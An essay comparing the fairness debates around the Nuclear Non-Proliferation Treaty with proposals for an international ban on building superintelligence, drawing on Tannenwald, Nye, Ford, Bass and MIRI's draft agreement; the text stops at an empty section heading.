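# Fairness, double standards and Global South views of limits on nuclear weapons and superintelligence

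## The nuclear order and the proposed norm on superintelligence

Rules that restrain a dangerous technology usually come after someone has built it. People have long asked whether such rules can be fair to latecomers in the case of nuclear weapons, and they now ask the same about artificial intelligence. The nuclear rule is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five states as nuclear-armed and bars all its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, in return for promises of disarmament and of help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many governments, most of them in poorer countries, hold that the five never kept those promises.

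The AI rule, so far only a proposal, is that no state or company should try to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities across nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies in the United States and China are much closer to building it than anyone else. This has raised the same suspicion that critics have had about the NPT for decades, that a rule presented as protection for everyone mainly protects the lead of those already ahead.

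### Two classes of state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under this definition, only timing separates China, which first tested in October 1964, from India, which first tested in 1974 and could join today only by giving up its weapons. The parties could move the date, but an amendment needs a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that inspects nuclear sites.

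The five nuclear-weapon states agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states get them. The other parties agree not to make nuclear weapons, receive them or seek help in making them. Article IV affirms every party's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits every party, the five included, to pursue negotiations in good faith on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and lawyers disagree about how much it requires.

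Under the NPT, a non-nuclear-weapon state must open all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities to IAEA inspection. For the five nuclear-weapon states, inspection is voluntary and reaches only a tiny fraction of their facilities, as the political scientist Tannenwald pointed out in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013). The treaties on chemical and biological weapons put the same ban on every party. Tannenwald accepts that rules can differ between states as long as the difference has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis is a bargain in which most states forgo nuclear weapons and the five work towards giving up theirs. She worries that states outside the five have come to see the treaty as a way of managing the status quo for the benefit of the dominant states.

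The treaty now has 191 parties and has had no end date since 1995. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the latest Review Conference, which the parties hold roughly every five years to take stock, ended without an agreed document for the third time running. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states afterwards that they were wrong to expect others to honour non-proliferation while neglecting disarmament themselves. However, the last attempt at consensus failed over a paragraph about Iran, so the outcome does not simply reflect that complaint.

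Four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined (Israel neither confirms nor denies having the bomb), and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. With these four included, the nuclear divide is not simply between rich and poor states. Tannenwald also reports a separate complaint from non-nuclear states that India and Israel seem to be treated more gently outside the treaty than Iran is inside it.

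### What the AI norm would forbid, and to whom

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave. States write some norms into treaties, but a norm can exist without one. One sign of a norm is that states that break it feel obliged to hide the fact or offer an excuse. New norms can also develop around a treaty without any change to its text. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States never to enrich uranium at home, and arms controllers began to treat this as the standard for other states, although the NPT does not prohibit enrichment.

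A superintelligence bid is a deliberate attempt by a state or company to build superintelligence. The word "bid" comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect rivals to answer any state's bid for sole dominance in AI with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The deterrence they describe treats states differently. Fear of one another restrains the superpowers, while chip tracking and export controls keep dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", which for them include small pariah states as well as terrorists. They also say openly that they want the broader Western world to stay at the forefront. A norm would be more demanding, because the leaders in AI would have to come to regard their own bids as illegitimate too.

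When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, five states already had nuclear weapons. Nobody has superintelligence, so a norm against trying to build it need not name any lawful owners. But only some countries have the means to try: chips, data centres, trained models and the people who know how to train them.

One of the most detailed versions of the proposed norm comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent, outside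 monitored facilities. Research that leads towards superintelligence would stop, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

The draft places the United States and China under the same prohibition as everyone else, and Scher and colleagues concede that it gives up the American lead. But those two states would have more power to administer and enforce the prohibition, because they would be the founding members of the council that runs the agreement, and others would join as the council saw fit. States that stayed out of the agreement would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. For states that try to build superintelligence anyway, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also lists sanctions, restrictions on assets and, as a last resort, narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities.

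Support for a ban on superintelligence comes mainly from campaigners, researchers and a few legislators. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, sponsors a call for prohibition, and the leading signatories named by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* are all North American, British or Irish. Miotti (2026) argued for a treaty on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. In the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence domestically and make it US foreign policy to extend the ban worldwide through agreements and export controls. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass.

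These proposals differ in what they forbid. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar set it at AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is low enough that people could argue over whether today's best models already meet it. The choice affects fairness because a low threshold would restrict the leading companies, while a very high one would barely restrict them for now and would leave them free to extend their lead.

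Governments have mostly asked for less than a ban. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers, including the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, common standards and a possible international institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They add that these measures should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. No leader from the United States, China or India signed. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to the account accompanying Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to go further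 and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### Hierarchy, hypocrisy and lock-in

Complaints about the NPT tend to conflate hierarchy and hypocrisy, two faults that can each occur without the other. Hierarchy means that a rule, by its own terms, gives some states rights it denies to others. Hypocrisy means breaking a principle that one demands others follow, or applying it selectively.

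| | The powerful keep their word | The powerful break it or pick and choose |
|---|---|---|
| **Unequal rule** | The NPT, had the five disarmed as they promised | The NPT as its critics see it: the five keep their arsenals and police everyone else |
| **Equal rule** | A ban on superintelligence bids that the United States and China obey like any other state | The same ban, with a great power running a secret project |

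The distinction between hierarchy and hypocrisy matters because the two charges need different evidence and different remedies. The NPT's hierarchy is evident from the clause that defines nuclear-weapon states by a cut-off date, and only a new treaty or complete disarmament would change it. A charge of hypocrisy depends on a record of conduct and an interpretation of what the accused state promised, so each side can accuse the other. At the 2026 Review Conference, the American representative called Iran a prolific violator of the treaty. Iran's representative replied that the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to eliminate their arsenals was itself a manifest violation.

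A rule that applies equally to everyone, and that everyone obeys, can still give those already ahead a lasting advantage by stopping others from catching up. This is called technological lock-in. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of how writers on AI use nuclear history, cites the plan as a failure that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The review also warns that AI schemes built around a club of advanced states risk dividing the world into tiers, as critics say the nuclear regime did.

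The MIRI draft names no privileged class, but it could still lock in the advantage of those who already have powerful models. Estimates used by Scher and colleagues put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the proposed ceiling. Existing models would stay in use, but a newcomer could not repeat either training run, so the date the agreement took effect would work rather like the NPT's cutoff of 1 January 1967. The comparison fits models that companies keep on their own servers better than it fits these two, which anyone can download. Better algorithms would normally help latecomers (Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year), but the draft would restrict that research as well.

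### The Global South

"Global South" is a loose political name for developing and formerly colonised countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. These countries have never voted as a bloc on the NPT. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, according to the roll call that the IAEA printed with the text. Twenty-one states abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and thirteen African states, as well as France, which the treaty would recognise as a nuclear power. Syria, Tunisia, Togo, Thailand and Venezuela were among the states that voted in favour. Argentina and Brazil eventually joined the treaty in the 1990s, while India stayed out and built a bomb.

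Views on AI in the Global South also vary. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) reported hopes in developing countries that AI will let them skip whole stages of technological development. Pakistan's *Express Tribune* ran an essay, *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), on whether the Global South will own AI or merely rent it. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) objects that most of the world has little say in how AI is built or governed. Access, ownership and a voice are different demands, and a ban could meet one while frustrating another. A government that mainly wants cheap access to existing models might lose little from a halt at the frontier, while one that hopes to train its own would lose a lot. China, which calls itself a developing country, fits the Global South category worst because it is both an NPT nuclear-weapon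 state and one of the two leaders in AI.

### Four positions

Four answers recur in arguments over whether unequal restraint can be fair:

- Unequal rules are worth their unfairness, because the spread of a dangerous technology would leave everyone less safe, including those the rules shut out.
- Inequality is fair only for as long as the privileged keep their side of the bargain.
- Denying technology to weaker states keeps them weak, whatever reason the stronger ones give.
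- One ban should bind everyone, with no privileged class even for a time.

People who hold these positions disagree about values, but much of their disagreement is about facts. The case for unequal rules depends on whether more owners would mean more danger. Those who stress the bargain need to show what the five nuclear-weapon states promised, how far they fell short, and that other states behave differently as a result. The case against technology denial depends on whether controls have held back civilian development or only weapons. An equal ban is worth little unless outsiders can detect cheating by a great power, and it may still be unfair if those in the lead keep their advantage after everyone stops.

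The effect of resentment on states' behaviour is especially hard to determine. Tannenwald describes liberal supporters of arms control who think that perceived unfairness weakens the NPT, and conservative critics who think that governments decide about the bomb on security grounds alone. The critics say that India, Iran and North Korea would have wanted one however well the nuclear powers behaved. She answers that states with no interest in acquiring a bomb regularly complain of unfairness. This is good evidence that the grievance is sincere, but it does not show whether those states would refuse an inspection or leave a treaty because of it.

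## The case that unequal rules are worth their unfairness

A person can accept every complaint about the NPT's unfairness and still want to keep the treaty. On this view, preventing nuclear war matters more than treating states equally, and war is less likely with nine nuclear-armed states than with thirty. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have the bomb in the 1970s. If the treaty helped keep the number down, it also protected the states it barred from having nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war could kill people far from the countries that fought it.

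Anyone who defends such a rule has to explain why one country may have the bomb and another may not. The political scientist Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, thinks this appeal to consistency is a weak argument for spreading the weapons, though he takes the resentment behind it seriously. One person's lies do not entitle everyone else to lie. People accept that only licensed doctors may prescribe morphine because the purpose is public safety. Strict consistency would also put no limit on the spread of the bomb. Mao was willing to let it spread widely, and soon after China's first test his government proposed helping Indonesia get nuclear weapons.

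Bass also asks readers to imagine that the United States and the Soviet Union had kept the bomb from the readers' own country for openly racist reasons, then destroyed each other in the Cuban missile crisis. The survivors would have every right to resent the racism, but they would mostly be relieved not to have shared the superpowers' fate.

The morphine comparison shows that a rule can restrict a dangerous thing without being unjust. It is a weaker defense of how the NPT chooses which states may have nuclear weapons. Doctors have to show that they are competent before they can prescribe morphine. The NPT recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state because it exploded a bomb before 1967, and the treaty has no test of how careful such states are.

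### Nye's conditions

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation policy under President Carter, defended unequal possession in a 1985 essay, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". He did not think that the danger of the weapons excused whatever their owners did. In a column in the Taipei Times (2005), he gave examples of the conditions under which countries could accept the inequality as moral:

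- The owners keep the weapons for self-defence only.
- They take special steps to make use less likely.
- The weapons help to preserve the independence of all states and do not serve imperial expansion.
- The owners reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit.

Nye thought that the NPT came close to reflecting such conditions. If states had debated in 1939 whether the United States should invent the bomb, he reasoned, they might have said that everyone should have it or no one. If they had known that Hitler's Germany would get it, they might have approved of Roosevelt building it first. Nobody can now undo the invention, and if every country agreed to disarm, a secretive dictatorship would be the most likely to cheat successfully. Nye therefore saw no safe way to reach equality soon through disarmament. He thought equality through more countries having the bomb would be worse, with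 more accidents, more crises and more chances for terrorists to get a weapon. A government that wants the bomb anyway imposes those risks on people outside its borders, who are entitled to refuse them.

Nye retold the argument in 2022 as a story about a neighbourhood, in Diplomatic Courier's *Will the Ukraine War Fuel Nuclear Proliferation*. Some householders, tired of break-ins, wire their homes with explosives that would also damage the house next door. Dismantling the system at once would be dangerous, but the neighbour can still ask the owners to use it only against intruders, guard against accidents and dismantle it when a safe way appears. The neighbour can also demand compensation for the risk, a condition Nye did not include in 2005. This addition is important because it means that states without the bomb bear a risk for other states' security and are owed something in return.

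The same article was about a nuclear-weapon state that had broken the conditions. Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then invaded and hinted at nuclear escalation to deter others from helping Ukraine. Nye called this very damaging to the NPT bargain and concluded that states should reinforce the treaty. Russia kept its status as a nuclear-weapon state because the NPT has no procedure for revoking it. This is a serious gap in Nye's position, because he can say when inequality would be just, but a state that fails his test loses only reputation. NTI's *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a reply to Nye's later writing on nuclear ethics, goes further, rejecting his conditions for just deterrence as impossible to meet in today's world.

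In office, Nye had found that restraint by the powerful was useful as well as decent. The Carter administration wanted other countries to stop extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel, because plutonium can also be used in bombs. The United States had a partly built plant in South Carolina for the same purpose. Nye recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987) that the administration decided not to go ahead with the plant, partly because it could hardly persuade others to give up something it was doing itself. The decision was a real sacrifice and infuriated American industry, but it applied only to a fuel process and not to warheads.

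### Ford's argument from the stakes

Ford (2011), a former American envoy on non-proliferation, defended the unequal rules much less conditionally in *Haves and Have-Nots*. He observed that almost every government, including most of the nuclear-armed ones, publicly agrees that the nuclear order is unfair, and he thought they should stop agreeing. Byzantium's rivals surely wanted Greek fire, the incendiary weapon whose recipe the emperors kept secret, but as far as he knew they did not complain that the monopoly was unjust.

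Ford's main premise is that preventing a catastrophe matters more than ordinary fairness. No earlier weapon could have destroyed humanity, so an unfair arrangement that prevents such a disaster is, in his words, "a perfectly good solution". Few people would accept a catastrophe for the sake of fairness, but governments rarely face that choice. They more often choose between arrangements that are about equally safe, and the size of the stakes is then no reason to prefer the less fair one.

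Unfairness can also make safety harder to achieve. Carter offered to help India's nuclear programme, and even suggested help with a heavy water plant, if India would open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India declined. Nye said in the 1987 interview that Indians had come to associate full inspection with the NPT, and the NPT with discrimination. This is one case, told by the side whose offer failed, and India had other reasons to keep its options open. Still, Ford accepts that complaints of unfairness will keep affecting diplomacy, whether they reflect real resentment or are a cynical excuse. By his own standard, they are a security problem if they lead a government to refuse inspectors.

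Nye next argues that letting more countries have the bomb would make things fairer but more dangerous. Some strategists disagree about the danger, because they expect that nobody would dare attack anybody if all were nuclear-armed. Nye replied that this assumes perfect rationality, and that regions differ in how often governments fall, how firmly civilians control the army and how secure communications are. He is probably right, because accidents can happen without bad intentions and every new arsenal is another place for one to happen. We can't reliably estimate how much danger each new owner adds, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945.

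Even if this premise holds, it counts only against those who want more states to have nuclear weapons. Ford grants that campaigners for abolition argue mainly from the danger of the weapons and treat fairness as a bonus, so his argument does not refute their position.

Finally, Ford responds to the many critics who say that nuclear weapons are useless in the modern world and that their owners could safely give them up. If they are right, he argues, being denied the weapons is no great injustice. If the weapons are instead decisive, the complaint of unfairness makes sense, but abolishing them will be understandably hard.

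The dilemma applies to anyone who makes both claims without qualification, but it can be avoided. A weapon can give its owner an advantage over a neighbour without one and still leave everybody worse off than if nobody had it, just as standing up at a concert improves the view only until everyone stands. The dilemma also depends on treating the injustice as a missed benefit. For Nye's householder next to the explosives, the injustice is exposure to danger. A state that has never wanted the bomb can make the same complaint without believing that the bomb is useful.

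### Danger from the weapons that already exist

Bass argues that if nuclear weapons are restricted because they are dangerous, the same reasoning applies to Washington and Moscow as well as Tehran. Under the strict standard he proposes, a state that wants nuclear weapons must face a radical enemy, have exhausted the reasonable alternatives, answer to its own people, avoid destabilising weapons and work to disarm quickly. He applies the same standard to states that already have arsenals and finds that today's distribution of weapons fails it. He concludes that much of the case against new nuclear states is also a case for moving the existing ones towards disarmament.

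Ford accepts that whether anyone should have nuclear weapons is a real moral question, but he sets it aside as having nothing to do with fairness. Yet his own test is "non-catastrophe", and he needs to explain why it should apply to a first warhead in Iran and not to the thousands that the United States and Russia already have. The best available answer is Nye's, that cutting arsenals too far or too fast would tempt states to cheat and make war more likely. That may be true of the last few hundred warheads, when a hidden stock could decide a war. It is much less plausible for large arsenals, which could shrink a long way before a state gained anything by hiding a few bombs.

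### Who judges stability, and for how long

Nye wrote in 2005 that non-proliferation is not hypocritical if it is based on an impartial and realistic estimate of the risks, but the NPT provides no impartial body to make that estimate. He also argued that Article VI cannot require prompt disarmament unless disarmament would enhance stability. In practice, the nuclear-weapon states decide for themselves whether it would. According to Tannenwald, states without the bomb worry that the double standard is permanent, while the nuclear powers worry about weak enforcement against countries such as Iran.

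US policy towards Israel shows how interest and judgement can mix. Asked in 1987 why Washington had put less pressure on Israel than on Pakistan, Nye said that the Israelis had probably had a nuclear capability for years and that nothing could reverse it. He called Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East a "useful diplomatic fiction" that the United States tended to support. There is a respectable argument for applying pressure where it might succeed. But Israel was also a friend, and a government in Islamabad or Cairo could not tell whether the friendship or the futility of pressure had counted for more.

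Claims to be a responsible owner have the same problem. Americans, Indians, Britons and Israelis often say that democracies are safer owners of nuclear weapons. Bass quotes the Indian political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta, who said that India met the criteria of a "responsible" nuclear power and that Iran, Pakistan, North Korea and China did not. Bass partly agrees that democracies are safer, since voters tend to punish leaders for disastrous wars. But he adds that nuclear weapons remove much of this advantage, because a launch decision may have to be made within minutes, which leaves it to a powerful executive under any constitution.

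The argument also sets no limit on how long the inequality may last. The scholar William Walker, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, described possession by the five as "a temporary trust" that the permanent norm of disarmament would eventually replace. Under Nye's weaker version, the owners reduce their arsenals only as politics allows. He thought in 2005 that the conditions for prompt disarmament did not exist while undemocratic states cheated on their obligations. Those conditions might never arise. Ford considers non-proliferation morally sustainable even if complete disarmament never comes.

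Yet Ford also concedes that attempts to stop military technologies from spreading generally fail in the long run, as happened with Pakistan. Nye's team persuaded France to reconsider selling Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, but Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead. Nye's defence was that this had gained time. If that is the most an unequal rule can do, its defenders ought to say what the time is for. Most would say it is for disarmament, which Ford treats as optional.

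### The same argument for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in the nonproliferation part of their strategy. They fear that if AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists spread widely, small groups could cause catastrophes. To keep advanced AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states, they propose that governments treat the chips like enriched uranium. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would stay with "responsible states". This would rule out publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

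The case for unequal rules is about as strong as it could be when the rules exclude terrorists. Terrorists have no territory to retaliate against, which makes deterrence nearly useless, and nobody owes them a fair share of the means to make a plague. The case is weaker for a pariah state, because it also contains hospitals, universities and millions of people who may have had no say in its policies. "Pariah" and "responsible" also describe a country's standing with other governments, which can change with an election in Washington. That makes these labels harder to verify than the NPT's cut-off date, which was arbitrary but which everyone could check.

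Most countries neither lead in AI nor threaten anyone. Kenya and Indonesia could presumably buy chips under licence, though it is unclear whether they would count as responsible enough to hold the weights of a powerful model. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sharing the benefits of AI once in their nonproliferation chapter and conclusion. The NPT at least gave such countries Articles IV and VI to hold the five nuclear-weapon states to, however badly those states kept their commitments.

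Denial would also harm these countries more than it did in the nuclear case. Ford could ask what a state loses by going without a weapon that its own diplomats call useless. Nobody calls AI chips useless, because they are used in medicine and business as well as war. Enriched uranium has a civilian use too, but a country without it can generate electricity in other ways.

The premise that more owners mean more danger fits the misuse of powerful models, because every extra group with access is another possible attacker. It fits superintelligence less well. If nobody could control such a system, the first one would already be dangerous, and one of today's leaders would almost certainly build it. Nye's argument about 1939, that a democracy had better get the bomb before a dictatorship does, applies here only if the democracy can control what it builds. Roosevelt's bomb could not act on its own,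 but a superintelligence could. Keeping chips away from small states does nothing to ensure that the first builder can control it.

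## The case that inequality is fair only if the bargain is kept

Most states without nuclear weapons accept that the NPT had to begin unequally, but not that the inequality can be permanent. They hold that five states may keep the bomb for a while because those states promised something in return, and that the arrangement is fair only as long as they deliver it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, told the latest Review Conference in its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) that non-proliferation derives its legitimacy from the larger aim of disarmament.

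Müller (2008), a German political scientist who studies arms control, lists in *Zwischen Macht und Gerechtigkeit* ("Between Power and Justice") three things that states get in return for going without nuclear weapons. They are safer because fewer countries have the weapons, they hope for economic gains from civil nuclear technology, and they have a promise from the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to disarm completely. He argues that only the three together meet these states' demand for fairness. He describes the five as legal owners of nuclear weapons for the time being.

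### Standards of fairness

Tannenwald defines justice as an equitable distribution of benefits and burdens, and fairness as a lack of bias, which means treating like cases alike. The political scientist Cecilia Albin developed further standards partly from interviews with senior negotiators, among them the acting head of the American delegation to the NPT's 1995 conference. Her standards in *Getting to Fairness* (2002) include reciprocity, meaning that parties respond to each other's concessions, and fair procedure, in which every party has a real say and nobody bullies the weak into signing.

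Negotiators rarely rely on one of these standards alone. Albin's example of a fair mixture is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Industrialised countries had to cut their emissions first, while developing countries got ten more years, along with money and technical help. In the long run, all countries were to share the costs equally.

The protocol's rules were unequal, but they exempted the countries least able to comply, and only until a set date. The NPT exempts five states that are among the most powerful in the world, and it sets no end date. Limited means can't justify that exemption, so those who think the inequality can be fair have to rely mainly on reciprocity.

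Reciprocity allows unequal concessions. The negotiators Albin studied looked for an overall balance in which each party gives as much as it can. By that standard, the five could disarm gradually, but they had to keep making progress. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals far below their Cold War peaks. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and every nuclear-armed state is modernising its forces. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026), a guest essay for a security think tank, concludes that demands for restraint are now one-sided.

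The NPT does better on procedure, at least at its own meetings. Review Conferences work by consensus, so even the smallest member can block a text. The United Nations' disarmament chief reported that all parties had found the 2026 conference transparent and inclusive. But states make some important decisions elsewhere, such as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that sets conditions for nuclear trade. In the Hiroshima Report, Müller counted developing countries' exclusion from such clubs as an injustice in its own right, although Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa belong to the Suppliers Group.

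The Nuclear Suppliers Group also provides the clearest example of similar countries being treated differently. Governments founded it mainly in response to India's first nuclear test. In 2008 it exempted India from the rule against nuclear trade with countries outside the NPT, after the United States pressed for a deal that would help the American nuclear industry and strengthen ties with Delhi. India opened its civil facilities to inspection but kept its weapons and remained free to build more. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it.

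Indian leaders thought the deal corrected an old injustice, and Tannenwald finds some justification for that, since the nuclear powers had sometimes dismissed India's views on disarmament. Many NPT members saw the deal as confirming that Western governments cared more about who had the weapons than about the weapons themselves. The deal also meant that a country could stay outside the treaty, build the bomb and still buy reactors.

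### Tannenwald's four grievances

Tannenwald sorts the complaints of non-nuclear-weapon states into four groups, the first of which is unequal security. Some countries have nuclear weapons, and others, such as the members of NATO, are protected by an ally's. The rest must rely on norms, law and morality. The NPT may make these countries safer from their neighbours, but it gives them much less protection against the nuclear powers. This is why the Non-Aligned Movement wants a legally binding promise from the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them.

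Enforcement is also one-sided. The IAEA monitors whether non-nuclear-weapon states keep their promise, and the UN Security Council can act against those that don't. No institution does this for disarmament, and the nuclear powers have firmly rejected proposals to create one. Müller adds that the five nuclear powers under the treaty are also the permanent members of the Security Council. States that neglect their own duty under Article VI therefore decide on sanctions against states that break other articles. Some of the difference comes from the duties themselves, because inspectors can find undeclared uranium but can't measure whether a state is negotiating in good faith.

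The grievance about inspections is partly that they cost money and can expose commercial secrets. The IAEA spends resources inspecting even Canada and Germany, though other countries are more likely to build a bomb, because treating everyone alike has symbolic value. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) asks the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of all their facilities too. If inspectors only look for secret bomb-making, the complaint about inspections is the weakest of the four, since the five make bombs openly. It is stronger if inspectors also verify disarmament. The movement wants binding checks that material removed from warheads never goes back into them.

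The remaining grievance is that the nuclear powers and their allies have been interpreting the right to peaceful technology more narrowly. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so many arms controllers want countries without such plants to forgo them, as the United Arab Emirates has, and rely on international fuel banks. These countries have already given up the bomb and would now be giving up enrichment too, while countries with plants kept them. Tannenwald compares this to the haves pulling up the drawbridge behind them. The resentment extends to America's friends. South Korean leaders thought it deeply unfair that the United States accepted enrichment in Europe and Japan but expected South Korea to do without it.

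The danger is real, and Müller himself writes that whoever masters the civil technology has the basis for the military one. But it does not justify allowing enrichment plants only in countries that already have them. Putting every plant under international control, including those in rich countries, would address the same danger without creating another privileged group.

### From transformation to status quo

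Tannenwald thinks the core of the problem is the suspicion that the Non-Proliferation Treaty merely manages the status quo, because the treaty was supposed to transform the nuclear order by reducing the number of recognised nuclear powers from five to none. People will accept an unequal rule as a step towards an equal one, even if they would reject the same rule as a permanent settlement. Tannenwald allows that the inequality may last a long time, but says it must eventually end.

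The number of warheads is therefore only part of the evidence, because American and Russian stockpiles have shrunk enormously since the Cold War without any change in who may lawfully have them. Signs that the owners intend to keep their weapons permanently are stronger evidence. Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact in 2010 to cooperate on maintaining their stockpiles. At the 2026 Review Conference, successive drafts of the final document dropped criticism of modernisation and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely. Many states resisted the weaker language on disarmament, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

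Distrust probably deepened because one side had to act first. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the bomb and accepted inspection when they joined, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states had to meet their main duty later, with no deadline. Once the others had joined, they had little left to withhold if the five delayed. Hisham Badr, an Egyptian ambassador whom Tannenwald quotes, said people in the Middle East felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

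MIRI's draft ban on superintelligence avoids this problem because the United States and China would have to stop their largest training runs as soon as the agreement bound anyone else. A promise to share the benefits of AI later would reintroduce the problem.

### What the non-nuclear states ask for

The Non-Aligned Movement wants a convention that would eliminate all nuclear weapons in phases, within a set time. Until then, it asks the five nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to report regularly on their progress. It also says every state has a right to the full range of civil nuclear technology, including enrichment, and opposes nuclear trade with countries that stay outside the NPT and its inspections.

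The New Agenda Coalition is much smaller and includes rich countries as well as developing ones. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden launched it in June 1998, just after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Slovenia and Sweden have since left. The coalition's declaration, the United Nations' *Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world* (1998), states the bargain plainly, saying that most of the world promised to go without the bomb in the context of binding commitments by the five nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament.

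Four of the eight founders (Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Sweden) appear on Müller's list of 26 countries that explored or pursued nuclear weapons and then stopped. South Africa had built some. Their claim to have given something up has more substance than the same claim would from a country that could never have made a bomb.

The Disarmament and Security Centre's *NATO and the New Agenda Coalition* explains that the coalition tried to bridge two approaches. The nuclear powers and their allies preferred to go step by step, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted a comprehensive plan. The coalition proposed concrete steps but tied them to complete elimination. At the 2026 Review Conference, the New Agenda Coalition (2026) asked for weapons to come off high alert and for binding, verifiable cuts. It also wanted the five nuclear powers to report in enough detail for others to compare them with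 one another and against agreed targets and deadlines, which would give others a practical way to judge good faith.

The New Agenda Coalition also disputes two arguments for unequal rules. It says that waiting for better security before disarming is at odds with history and the law. The historical record partly supports this, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed several limits on their arsenals during the Cold War. The Coalition's *Failure by the nuclear-weapon States to progress their nuclear disarmament obligations* (2024) rejects any distinction between responsible and irresponsible owners of nuclear weapons, on the ground that deterrence always rests on a threat to use them. That goes too far, because an owner that guards against accidents and keeps its threats to a minimum is less dangerous than one that does neither, even if both ought to disarm.

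States without nuclear weapons also have to keep their side of the bargain. Müller reports that at the 2005 Review Conference, non-aligned countries refused any strengthening of the non-proliferation rules and made a show of solidarity with Iran, although many were uneasy about its nuclear activities. They were protesting because the United States and France had disowned disarmament commitments they had accepted five years earlier. The protest is understandable, but a state that insists on others keeping a bargain weakens its case when it shields a state that may be breaking one. An American official quoted by Tannenwald argued that slow disarmament would disappoint many countries, while an Iranian arsenal would threaten the treaty's existence.

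Neither group concludes that its members may now build nuclear weapons. The New Agenda Coalition calls the treaty's role in preventing the spread of these weapons undeniable, and the Non-Aligned Movement urges the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty to join it as non-nuclear-weapon states. The usual response to the broken promise is to refuse further obligations, such as stricter inspections or tighter rules on withdrawal.

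### Interest and fairness

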